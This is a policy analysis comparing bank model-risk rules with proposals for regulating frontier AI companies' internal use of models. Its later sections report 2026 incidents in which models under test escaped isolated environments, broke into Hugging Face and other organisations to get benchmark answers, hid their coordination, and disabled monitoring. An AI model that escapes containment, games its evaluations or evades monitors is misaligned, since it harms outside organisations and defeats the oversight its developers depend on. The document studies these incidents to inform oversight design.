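The bank kept an inventory of the models it was using, developing or had recently retired. Each entry listed the model's purpose, any limits on its use, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation. This helped the bank notice when several models relied on the same assumption and could fail together, much as the checks at Minot did.

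The board of directors was ultimately responsible for how a bank governed its models. The board or its delegates approved the bank's policy on models each year, and senior managers carried it out and reported significant risks to the board. Internal auditors checked that validators were doing their job but did not repeat the validation.

These procedures were meant to produce effective challenge, which is critical review of a bank's model by informed people with the independence and standing to force changes. The Federal Reserve and OCC say this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's success has the wrong incentive, one who cannot follow the mathematics lacks competence, and one whom a trading manager can ignore lacks influence.

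The two agencies did not expect a model's users to provide this challenge on their own, because people are less likely to question a result that favours them. Within a year, the conduct of traders at JPMorgan Chase had strongly supported this view.

### The London Whale, 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of excess deposits. Its London traders also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In early 2012 their trades were large enough to disturb the world market, and the press began trying to identify the "London Whale" behind them. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

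JPMorgan limited the traders' risk partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day in ordinary markets. The bank calculated it so that losses should exceed the estimate on about five trading days in every 100. The Chief Investment Office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had a limit of $125 million.

In 2011 the office began developing a new VaR model and gave the job to Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders and had never designed one. Hagan told the Subcommittee that Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, pressed him to finish quickly. In December Martin-Artajo sent his superior a plan to cut the office's risk-weighted assets, the figure that helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. Changes to models would account for $7 billion of the cut. Only $0.5 billion of that would come from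 the VaR model, but the model also determined how much risk the traders could take.

The traders had some evidence that the old model overstated risk. Hagan pointed out that losses had not exceeded its estimate on any day in the previous year, whereas they would have exceeded an accurate model's estimate on about a dozen days. This was a good reason to investigate the old model, but it did not show that the new one was accurate.

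On 16 January 2012 the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. The bank's risk managers told chief executive Jamie Dimon that a new model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44 per cent, and on 23 January he approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The same day, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

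The model reviewers were formally independent because they worked in JPMorgan's risk division, outside the trading office. They found mathematical and operational problems and asked the developers for plans to fix them. Nobody set deadlines, and the developers never completed the plans. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, but this time it did only limited testing against past results. The reviewers approved the model on 30 January, two weeks after the first breach.

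The bank applied the new model from 27 January, which cut the office's VaR for that day from $132 million to $66 million. This brought the office below its usual $95 million limit without its having to sell anything. A recommendation to lower the limit to $70 million to match the new model was not adopted.

The new model also contained mistakes. Hagan had no automatic feed of trading data, so every trading day he entered figures into several spreadsheets by hand, which often took hours. The reviewers had called this process "error prone" but approved the model. JPMorgan's investigators later found a calculation error that had probably halved the model's estimate of price volatility, and a component that the reviewers had never approved.

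From the end of 2011 to the end of March 2012, the portfolio's net notional value (the face value of its contracts after offsetting opposite positions) grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. The office did not exceed its VaR limit again while the new model was in use. Under the old model, it would have been over the limit continuously from mid-January. The bank went back to the old model in May.

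The reviewers knew enough to find the model's faults but let it go ahead before the developers had fixed them. JPMorgan's investigators found some evidence that pressure had sped up the review and might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook problems. In the terms of the 2011 guidance, the reviewers had competence but too little influence, a weakness that would be hard to see from an organisation chart.

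The Subcommittee thought that ordering the traders back under the limit in January would have reduced or perhaps prevented the losses. This is plausible, but the bank also ignored warnings from risk measures it had not changed. Between January and April the office breached its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times. In early March another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in an extremely bad year. A risk manager in the office wrote that the results looked like "garbage". The bank's head of model risk defended them, saying the figure had risen because the portfolio had grown. The traders bought another $40 billion of positions that month. The estimate was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, since it described a one-in-100 outcome, but the warning was sound.

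The OCC also missed the problem. JPMorgan had reported the new model and the lower figures in routine notices, but the OCC asked no questions at the time. In November 2012 it told JPMorgan that the bank had not properly reviewed several VaR models and had used others without the required regulatory approval. It called the bank's management of these models an unsafe and unsound practice. The Subcommittee recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers measured risk, a test that a supervisor could have applied in January 2012 without understanding the mathematics.

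### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from banks and advances in modelling, and said that a bank's effort should match its risks.

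*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, reports complaints that the old guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended, especially for small banks. In 2025 the OCC had already told small banks that they did not have to validate their models every year (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
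|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All sizes, with less expected of banks that use models less | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that meets the definition | Only complex methods, not simple arithmetic or most fixed-rule software |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Use before validation | When validation is not feasible, for example for lack of data | Also when there is an urgent business need |
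| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on pay, authority and reporting lines | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Board's role | Approves the policy on models every year | No specific duties |

The guidance may also be relevant to banks below the $30 billion figure that have many complex models or unusual activities. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that the agencies took the figure from the OCC's dividing line for community banks.

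Under the new approach, a bank decides how closely to watch a model based on its materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much it affects business decisions. A model that measures the risk of a large loan portfolio needs thorough checks. If a model forecasts how many customers will visit a branch, the bank may only need to identify it and monitor its performance. This lets validators spend more time on models that could cause serious losses, but the bank decides which models those are.

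SR 26-2 would still cover a model like the one JPMorgan adopted in 2012, which ran on spreadsheets but applied statistical theory to a huge portfolio at a bank with far more than $30 billion in assets. The provision for urgent business needs is more worrying, because Martin-Artajo could have argued that a breached risk limit was an urgent need and that the traders should have the new model before the reviewers finished. The guidance recommends extra controls in such cases, including limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. But reviewers who cannot delay a model may also struggle to get the business to accept limits on it.

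The guidance also tells banks that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, the agencies keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model management. The OCC could therefore still make the finding it made against JPMorgan in 2012, but that finding came after the bank's losses. Examiners' criticism is most useful earlier, when a bank can still fix a model cheaply.

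Sullivan & Cromwell expects the change to reduce the burden on banks. The law firm notes that the 2011 guidance was also formally non-binding, but it referred to "supervisory expectations", so banks could not be sure what would happen if they ignored it. The firm advises banks to keep protections suited to their own risks. The new text no longer explicitly requires contingency plans for models bought from other companies, and the firm urges banks to take care over these plans.

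In Orrick's view, the agencies now put less emphasis on validators' independence. They write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank is organised. This is a smaller change than it seems, because under the 2011 guidance supervisors were also supposed to judge independence by actions and outcomes. JPMorgan's reviewers had a separate reporting line that did not help enough, but without it they might have found it even harder to object.

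### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, such as conventional machine-learning systems that score loan applicants. Banks should choose suitable controls for the excluded systems through their general risk management.

A practical argument for the exclusion is that much of validation consists of comparing estimates with outcomes, and a letter drafted by a chatbot contains no estimate to compare. The 2011 definition would probably not have covered the chatbot either, since its output is not quantitative. However, it could have covered a generative system that estimated a borrower's chance of default. The novelty of such a system is a reason to check it more, and the 2011 guidance itself treated complexity and uncertain assumptions as sources of greater risk.

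The OCC announced in April that the agencies planned to request information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The answers could lead to separate guidance.

Britain's principles for managing model risk resemble the American guidance of 2011. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks in Britain, published them in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. One of the five principles is independent validation, and each bank must make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk. The British definition of a model also includes methods with qualitative output, so it can cover a system that produces text.

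## Which mechanisms could carry over to internal AI use

When a bank builds a model for its own use, its supervisor can ask who checked it, but a company that uses a new AI model for its own research mostly has no such supervisor. Two papers examined this gap from opposite starting points.

Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for pathogens, new chemicals, pesticides, research reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices. They concentrated on pathogens, chemicals and pesticides, where they thought accidents would most resemble the fast, far-reaching and hard-to-reverse ones they feared from AI. They took the idea of disaster plans written jointly by companies and governments from the incident plans of pathogen laboratories, and the idea of limiting which staff may use a model from the test marketing of chemicals.

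Stix and colleagues left out the requirement that gives the rules for other dangerous technologies most of their force, which is that an agency must agree before the work starts. They addressed their recommendations to the AI companies, which would write the policies, appoint the overseers and act only when a model crossed a threshold fixed in advance. They said this reflected the scope of their work, not a judgement about what would work best. They also left out drug trials, although the 30-day notice for a first trial fits research inside a company rather well.

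Kwon and Casper examined AI laws in the European Union, California and New York, along with a US federal bill. They found that the texts are often unclear about whether they cover internal use, that the required checks happen at set moments although internal systems keep changing, and that regulators cannot ask about systems they do not know exist. They used other industries mainly to argue that secrecy need not keep an AI regulator from examining internal systems, since bank, nuclear and drug regulators see trade secrets without publishing them. They described options and their drawbacks but recommended none, and did not work out what a company would file.

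### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), was the first of three similar state laws. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed text that predates the signed law and may differ from it.

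All three laws cover "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Enacted September 2025 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Developer must file a statement identifying itself | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
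| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. However, each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its safety assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper pointed out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The Illinois text uses the word without defining it either.

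European law is less clear on internal use. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a provider puts into service "for own use". Stix and colleagues, including Pistillo, took this to include internal deployment, but Pistillo later called the question open in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Developers of general-purpose models may sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code has detailed rules on what a model report must contain, but that report is due when a signatory places a model on the market. For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

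### Registering the models as well as the company

Under the federal bill, the Energy Department could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that the Department would first have to know that the developer had a model worth asking about. Registration solves this problem by requiring the holder to report the model.

New York and Illinois have adopted a limited form of registration. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not which models it has. The Illinois text sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a full year of penalties would be less than 0.1 per cent of revenue.

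Under rules like those for select agents, a developer would register each model above some level of danger. It would submit plans for guarding the weights and handling incidents, name a responsible official, and let inspectors in before it received a certificate. The rules would apply to any such model the developer possessed, including one it had stopped using, because the weights would still be worth stealing.

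Deciding which models belong on the list is harder. A threshold based on computing power is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it will include some harmless models and miss some harmful ones. Tests for dangerous capabilities track the risk more closely, though the company usually runs them itself. Kwon and Casper describe the same trade-off between criteria that track risk and criteria that regulators can verify. A register could use computing power to decide who must file and test results to decide how strict the conditions are.

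### A 30-day notice, worked through

None of these state laws makes a company wait before it uses a new model internally. The quarterly summaries may arrive after that use has begun. A 30-day notice like the one for drug trials would require the company to file before it starts.

A developer finishes training a model in February. It wants 300 researchers to use the model as an agent that writes code, runs experiments and prepares training data for the next model. On 1 March it files a notice. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of disclosures that could supply most of the contents:

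- how the model relates to the company's public models, and how it scores on tests of AI research skill;
- which tasks it will do, how long it will run without a person steering it, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert will review;
- how the company monitors the model, and whether staff have tried to make the model fool the monitors;
- which uses the company forbids, who will have access, and what happens if the model misbehaves.

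In this example, the kind of work a model does triggers the notice. Charnock and colleagues cover any model that performs privileged tasks, such as AI research or maintaining core systems, even if customers can also use it. This trigger is better than the usual definition of internal deployment, which would let a company avoid giving notice by selling access to a few customers.

While it waits, the company may keep testing the model in a sealed environment, much as a drug company may continue its animal studies. The AI company may not connect the model to its real code or training data. If the regulator raises no objection, the researchers can start on 31 March.

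Suppose that on 19 March, 18 days into the review, a reviewer notices that the company tested its monitoring only on an older and weaker model, and asks about it. The company sends new results on 29 March. If the question only paused the clock, the remaining 12 days would run from 29 March, and work could start on 10 April. If the regulator instead ordered something like a clinical hold, it would have 30 days to consider the answer, until 28 April, and the company could not start without its agreement.

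Besides the 18-day difference, the two rules differ in what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. After a pause, the work can still begin, so an overworked office causes no further delay. After a hold, the model stays switched off until the regulator approves it, which in effect makes the notice a licence. It would make sense to use a pause when documents are missing and a hold when there is evidence of danger.

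The company will change the model as soon as it is in use, so the rule also has to specify which changes require a new filing. The Code of Practice lists extra tools and more computing power during use as reasons to update a model report. Drug, device and reactor rules suggest other changes to include.

| Change | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Routine retraining, with test results inside the filed limits | Records it |
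| More users, up to the filed maximum | Records it |
| A fix that removes an immediate danger | Makes it at once and reports it within days |
| Permission to start training runs or edit live code | Files again and waits 30 days |
| Unsupervised runs of a day instead of an hour | Files again and waits 30 days |
| Weaker monitoring | Files again and waits 30 days |
| Test scores more than 5 per cent above the filed ones | Files again and waits 30 days |

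The last row depends on which earlier version the company uses for comparison. If daily retraining raises a score by 0.5 per cent each time, no single update comes near 5 per cent, but after 60 days the score is about 35 per cent higher (1.005⁶⁰ ≈ 1.35). Kwon and Casper worry about this kind of drift because the existing rules let the company decide whether a change is material. If the company must compare each version with the one in its last filing, the tenth update exceeds the 5 per cent threshold. The rule would also need to let the company keep using the previous version during the new 30 days, or every improvement would stop the work.

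### The cost of waiting

Developers can fairly object that a month is a long time. Kwon and Casper accept that the first company with a powerful internal model gains advantages that compound, and competitors in other countries would not have to wait. Companies already hold finished models back for months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but that doesn't answer the objection, because they use the models internally during those months and the rule would postpone internal use.

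Much of the month can overlap with other work. A company could submit each part of the filing when it is ready, as the FDA's new pilot allows for drugs. Charnock and colleagues note that developers already report scores on two demanding tests of research and coding skill when they release models, so repeating those tests for internal models should not be a great burden. They propose new scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Some delay would remain, and nobody can yet say how often a review would find a problem serious enough to justify it.

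The rule might also catch ordinary experiments, and Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn line could discourage useful research. The sealed environment partly addresses this, since a team could test a hundred variants there without filing anything. The wait would apply only when a model began doing work the company relied on or gained access to sensitive systems.

The regulator could probably manage the number of notices. If ten developers each filed once a month, it would receive 120 a year, less than a tenth of the number of initial drug applications that the FDA's main drug centre received in 2013. Finding people who can judge the notices would be harder. New York and Illinois already charge large developers to cover the cost of administering their laws, and the same fees could pay for specialists.

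Companies will also worry about secrecy, because the share of computing power a developer spends on internal models could reveal its strategy. Charnock and colleagues think publishing it might push competitors to go faster. They suggest giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders and only a summary to the public. The state laws already exempt the internal-use summaries from public records requests.

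### Limits on users and uses

Once a model is in use, a cap keeps it within the terms of the filing. Stix and colleagues propose that each company write an internal usage policy with levels of access. For example, security researchers might get full use of a new model while the sales team gets none. They also suggest limiting the percentage of critical code that a model may write on its own. The limits would depend on the results of tests run before internal use, and a more capable model would get fewer users.

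Some companies have promised some controls on internal use. In 2025 OpenAI's safety policy applied to important agents that the company used only internally, and Anthropic's policy aimed at safe use by its own employees. California makes large developers comply with the frameworks they publish, so a cap written into a framework would bind the company. But the developer chooses whether to include a cap and may later raise it if it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days.

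The SL-1 reactor shows the risk of letting owners who want more power decide whether an increase is significant. An AI company could propose its own cap, as a chemical firm does for test marketing, but would then need outside consent to exceed it.

### A committee inside and a board outside

Stix and colleagues divide the internal review between two groups. A team of employees tests the model, puts the technical limits in place and writes a report. A separate board reads the report and decides whether the company may use the model and who gets access. The board can also look at daily usage, audit permissions after a near miss and call in outside experts. Stix and colleagues would prefer the board to consist of outsiders, or eventually of government officials.

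This resembles an institutional biosafety committee with more outsiders. No current AI law requires anything similar. Under the state laws, developers must describe their "internal governance practices" but can design them as they choose. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes a board committee, an external auditor and internal controls, according to the Associated Press. Two simple additions from biosafety would be a minimum number of members with no other tie to the company, and minutes that a regulator could read. Stix and colleagues also warn that an external board has limited power if someone can dissolve or overrule it, and they cite the fate of OpenAI's previous board.

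A company's own committee still answers to the company. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could offer a precedent for adding a small outside group with security clearances and a legal right to enter the company's facilities, read its records and question its staff. The group would publish what it safely could, and the company's chief executive would have to accept or reject each recommendation in writing. Its work would begin when the company registered a dangerous model and continue for as long as the company held it.

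Companies have pledged something close to the access, but not the written reply. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and that OpenAI promised to do the same. There is some evidence that such access is useful. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, who works for METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. However, a company can withdraw its invitation to evaluators, and the pledges do not give them a right that a court would enforce. A law could add that right and a deadline for the written reply without giving the board power to stop the work.

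### Validators and an inventory

An outside board with a few members could not test every system, so people inside the company would do the routine checking, as they do in a bank. Kwon and Casper note that a company may copy one tested system into several variants, each of which then develops separately. An inventory like a bank's would list every variant in use, and independent validators would check each one before first use and again after large changes. These validators would also need the power to delay a model, because JPMorgan's reviewers found faults in a model and approved it anyway.

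The Illinois audits are the closest existing law comes to this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither of the other two states requires them. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of California's bill would have required annual audits from 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

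Under the Illinois text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

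These are stronger protections than the FDA's pilot has for its advisers, but the auditor's job is narrower than a bank validator's. The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and does not have to test whether a given model is safe to use, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The auditor may recommend improvements to the company's procedures, but the company does not have to respond. An inventory of models would at least let the auditor pick one and ask for its test results.

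### Two people for the weights

Some acts are dangerous enough that no employee should be able to do them alone. Stix and colleagues cite the dual control of nuclear weapons, and a similar practice in computing where two people must authorise a command, as patterns for restricting access to internal models. An AI company could require two people to authorise copying the weights, changing the training of the next model or switching off monitoring. As in the Air Force, the second person would have to understand the task.

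The rule would apply whenever someone attempted one of these acts, whatever the reason. The state laws require developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and from their own staff, but set no minimum standard. Kwon and Casper list stronger measures, such as development systems cut off from the internet and special hardware that keeps weights from leaving. They point out that competition discourages such protection because it is expensive and slows a company down. Limiting two-person control to a short list of acts would keep the burden small, because most researchers never need to copy a model's weights.

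AI agents make it less clear who counts as a person here. Stix and colleagues suggest that usage policies may have to set access rights for AI systems as well as for staff. If an agent asks to change the training code and another copy of the same model approves, any fault they share will pass both checks, much as one mistake passed several groups at Minot. At least one approval should therefore come from a human who has read the change.

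### Reporting incidents that hurt nobody

AI law has copied reporting more fully than any other mechanism, down to the short deadlines. The weakness is in what counts as an incident. All three state laws count stolen or altered weights and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured as a result. They also count harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

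If a thief copied a frontier model and nobody had yet come to harm, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably fall outside most of the definition too, unless OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in the way the last category describes. The European Code is broader, since it includes serious cybersecurity breaches even when the developer never releases the model.

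Pathogen laboratories must report releases even when nobody falls ill. A comparable rule for AI would require a report whenever weights left their approved location, an agent acted outside its permissions, or monitoring failed while a model was running. The rule could also borrow the 7-day and 15-day reporting deadlines from drug trials, with the 7-day deadline applying to events that could have killed someone.

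Such reports depend on someone noticing a problem and being willing to speak up. California and Illinois protect employees who work on safety risks if they report a danger, and they require large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. New York has no such provision. Kwon and Casper consider these protections essential because employees may be the only people who can tell a regulator that a company has left something out.

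## Where the analogies with internal AI use fail

An internal AI model differs from a drug, a reactor or a germ in ways that weaken some of the mechanisms borrowed from their regulation. Few of these differences weaken every mechanism, because the older regimes work differently from one another. For example, drug regulators rely on a company's wish to sell, but regulators of research reactors do not.

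### A model that keeps changing

A drug company tests the same molecule from the first volunteer to the last, so its early results remain evidence about the product, but an AI developer may retrain an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper add that the boundaries of such a system are hard to define, since a research model can call on other models, edit the code they depend on and start training runs that change how it later behaves. In their view, no single checkpoint catches the combined risk.

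This is a serious objection to approving one tested version, as in drug and device trials. It matters much less for registration, because a laboratory registers as the holder of a pathogen and stays responsible for every culture grown from it.

The analogy with reactor licences also holds, partly because reactor cores change, as AI models do. SL-1's core lost boron and its control rods began to stick. A modern licence sets binding limits on power and shutdown margin that apply however the core has changed. An AI regulator could similarly limit an agent's permissions and running time, and let the developer retrain the model within those limits. Kwon and Casper suggest checking compliance through logs of every modification, test and incident, and periodic access for inspectors.

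Limits on an AI model's abilities are harder to enforce than limits on a reactor's power, because instruments show the reactor's power at any moment, while a developer can learn what a retrained model can do only by testing it again.

### Nothing as firm as a dose

Regulators of drugs and chemicals can start from quantities that anyone with the right equipment can check, such as milligrams per kilogram or tonnes per year. A list of pathogens is nearly as objective, since a flask either contains the plague bacterium or does not. The score on a capability test, by contrast, depends on the tasks, tools and time that testers give the model. Kwon and Casper warn that companies may also train models to pass these tests.

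Unlike a drug, an AI model can tamper with the tests used to evaluate it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on a benchmark of hacking skill. According to OpenAI (2026), the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers. A model that is good enough at hacking can therefore make its own hacking score worthless.

Dose limits, tonnage thresholds and lists of named hazards are therefore poor templates for AI. Model inventories like those banks keep, duties to report incidents and rules requiring two people to approve copying the weights remain useful because they don't need a precise measure of danger.

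The older measures are also less informative than they look. TeGenero knew its exact dose of TGN1412 but badly misjudged the effect. Under REACH, a tonne of poison counts the same as a tonne of something harmless. These measures are useful mainly because companies and officials can agree on them, and AI has some measures like that too.

Kwon and Casper mention capping the total computing used to run a model until it meets a regulator's requirements. The cap would be hard to evade and would limit what the model could do in the meantime, but it would treat safe and dangerous models alike. It might also have to be low, since Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours.

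### Unreleased does not mean contained

A new drug that stays in its maker's laboratory can harm few people outside it. The notice outlined for AI models would let a company keep testing a model in a sealed environment while the regulator reads the filing. This relies on a similar assumption, that a sealed model can harm few people outside, and three incidents in 2026 showed how weak that assumption is.

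The first was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, released for sale that month, and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models reached Hugging Face's production database and, according to Metz and Stone, downloaded source code. They also used four accounts at four other online services.

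Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion. It announced this on 16 July and told law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI stated on 21 July that its own security team had discovered the activity, but did not say when. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff saw the signs only on the weekend after Hugging Face's announcement.

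In August OpenAI disclosed that by 26 May an internal team had seen models under test reach the internet. Metz and Stone report that the company conceded early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accounts are consistent if staff saw models reach the internet in May but learned only in July that the models had attacked another company. In that case OpenAI had the first warning, although the victim detected the attack.

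The second disclosure came on 30 July, when Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest case to April. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three cases by the next day. It told the organisations on 27 July. Two of them had not noticed the intrusions, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

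In September a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of what is known comes from the two companies' own reviews, so no one knows how many cases there were at companies that have not looked.

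These incidents undermine the case for basing AI rules on the small-quantity exemption for chemical research or on any waiting period that leaves testing unsupervised. Pathogen rules are a much better precedent because they were written for hazards that can spread. Inspectors visit a laboratory before it receives its registration, and the EPA kept living microorganisms out of the small-quantity exemption because they can multiply. An AI regulator could likewise approve the test environment before approving the model for real work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links more capable models to greater risks from developing and testing them internally.

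The comparison with pathogens is also imperfect. A laboratory can work on them behind sealed doors, but a coding agent is useful partly because it is connected to other systems. OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training, so isolation is possible at that stage, but it would be harder to maintain once staff used the model in their daily work. Theft of the weights would be a worse problem than any of these intrusions, because the developer could not switch off the stolen copy.

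### Research that is also production

The American exemption for chemical research ends once production begins. But an AI model that helps build its successor does both at once, because research is a large part of what the company produces. Kwon and Casper add that there may be no clear first day of use. Staff try the model on small tasks, give it more access, and at some point come to depend on it.

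Exemptions based on purpose, such as the chemical exemptions and export law's exclusion for fundamental research, transfer badly to internal AI use. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up commercial development should not qualify for it, but nobody has tested where the boundary lies.

Registration rules cover pathogens whatever they are used for, and a reactor needs a licence whether or not it earns money. Bank supervisors wrote their guidance on models because banks relied on models in everyday business. None of these rules requires anyone to separate research from production.

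An AI rule could apply according to what a model does, whether or not the work counts as research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Calling the work research would not exempt a company, but officials would still have to decide which uses were too minor to report.

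### Leverage without a later approval

The FDA can get companies to report bad news because it later decides whether they may sell the drug. No American statute requires AI developers to get comparable approval, and refusing permission to sell would have little effect on a model like OpenAI's prototype, which the company never planned to release.

Internal AI use involves no sale, which removes the main incentive to comply in the case of drug rules and part of the incentive in the case of device rules. This does not affect reactor licences, pathogen registration or biosafety committees, which never relied on a sale. A university obeys its reactor licence because it cannot run its research reactor without one, and it accepts biosafety committees in return for grants. In these cases the authority controls something the organisation wants now.

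For AI, Kwon and Casper suggest instead barring a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies with the rules. This would put pressure on a company that sells other models, even if the one in question is never released, but not on a company that sells none.

The US government has also found leverage without a formal approval step, for example by using export controls against Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that the restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations, and they cite legal scholars who find such methods less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a newer federal framework as a de facto licensing system. The government had not published it by mid-October, and it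 was unclear which models it covered. Companies may therefore be unable to read the rules, which would make it hard to plan their internal safety work around them.

### Insiders that are not human

The two-person rule and the personnel reliability program guard a warhead only against people, because a warhead cannot act on its own. An AI agent can be both the hazard and one of the insiders. According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests.

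Using another AI as the second person in a two-person rule is a doubtful solution. METR used AI models to help analyse the July attack, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous". The models were similar to the ones METR was investigating, so the check had much the same weakness as pairing two launch officers at Malmstrom who had both cheated.

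People cannot approve every action either. Forlini reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the attack, which lasted from 9 to 13 July. Over five full days, that averages about one every 25 seconds.

Two-person control is a poor way to supervise everything an AI agent does. Most reliability screening also has no equivalent for a model, which has no police record or former employers. But two-person control still works for its original purpose of stopping one employee from acting alone, for example by copying a model's weights.

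The two-person rule can also restrain agents if it does not depend on their obedience. In a missile silo, the keys are too far apart for one officer to turn both. An AI company could keep the credentials for a few critical acts, such as changing the next model's training, out of its agents' reach until two people supplied them. The July agents used stolen credentials, so the company would have to test this barrier as rigorously as the sealed environment.

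### People who never agreed to the risk

Informed consent is central to protecting volunteers in drug trials, who learn about the risks and sign a form. It has no counterpart for outsiders whom an internal model may harm. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

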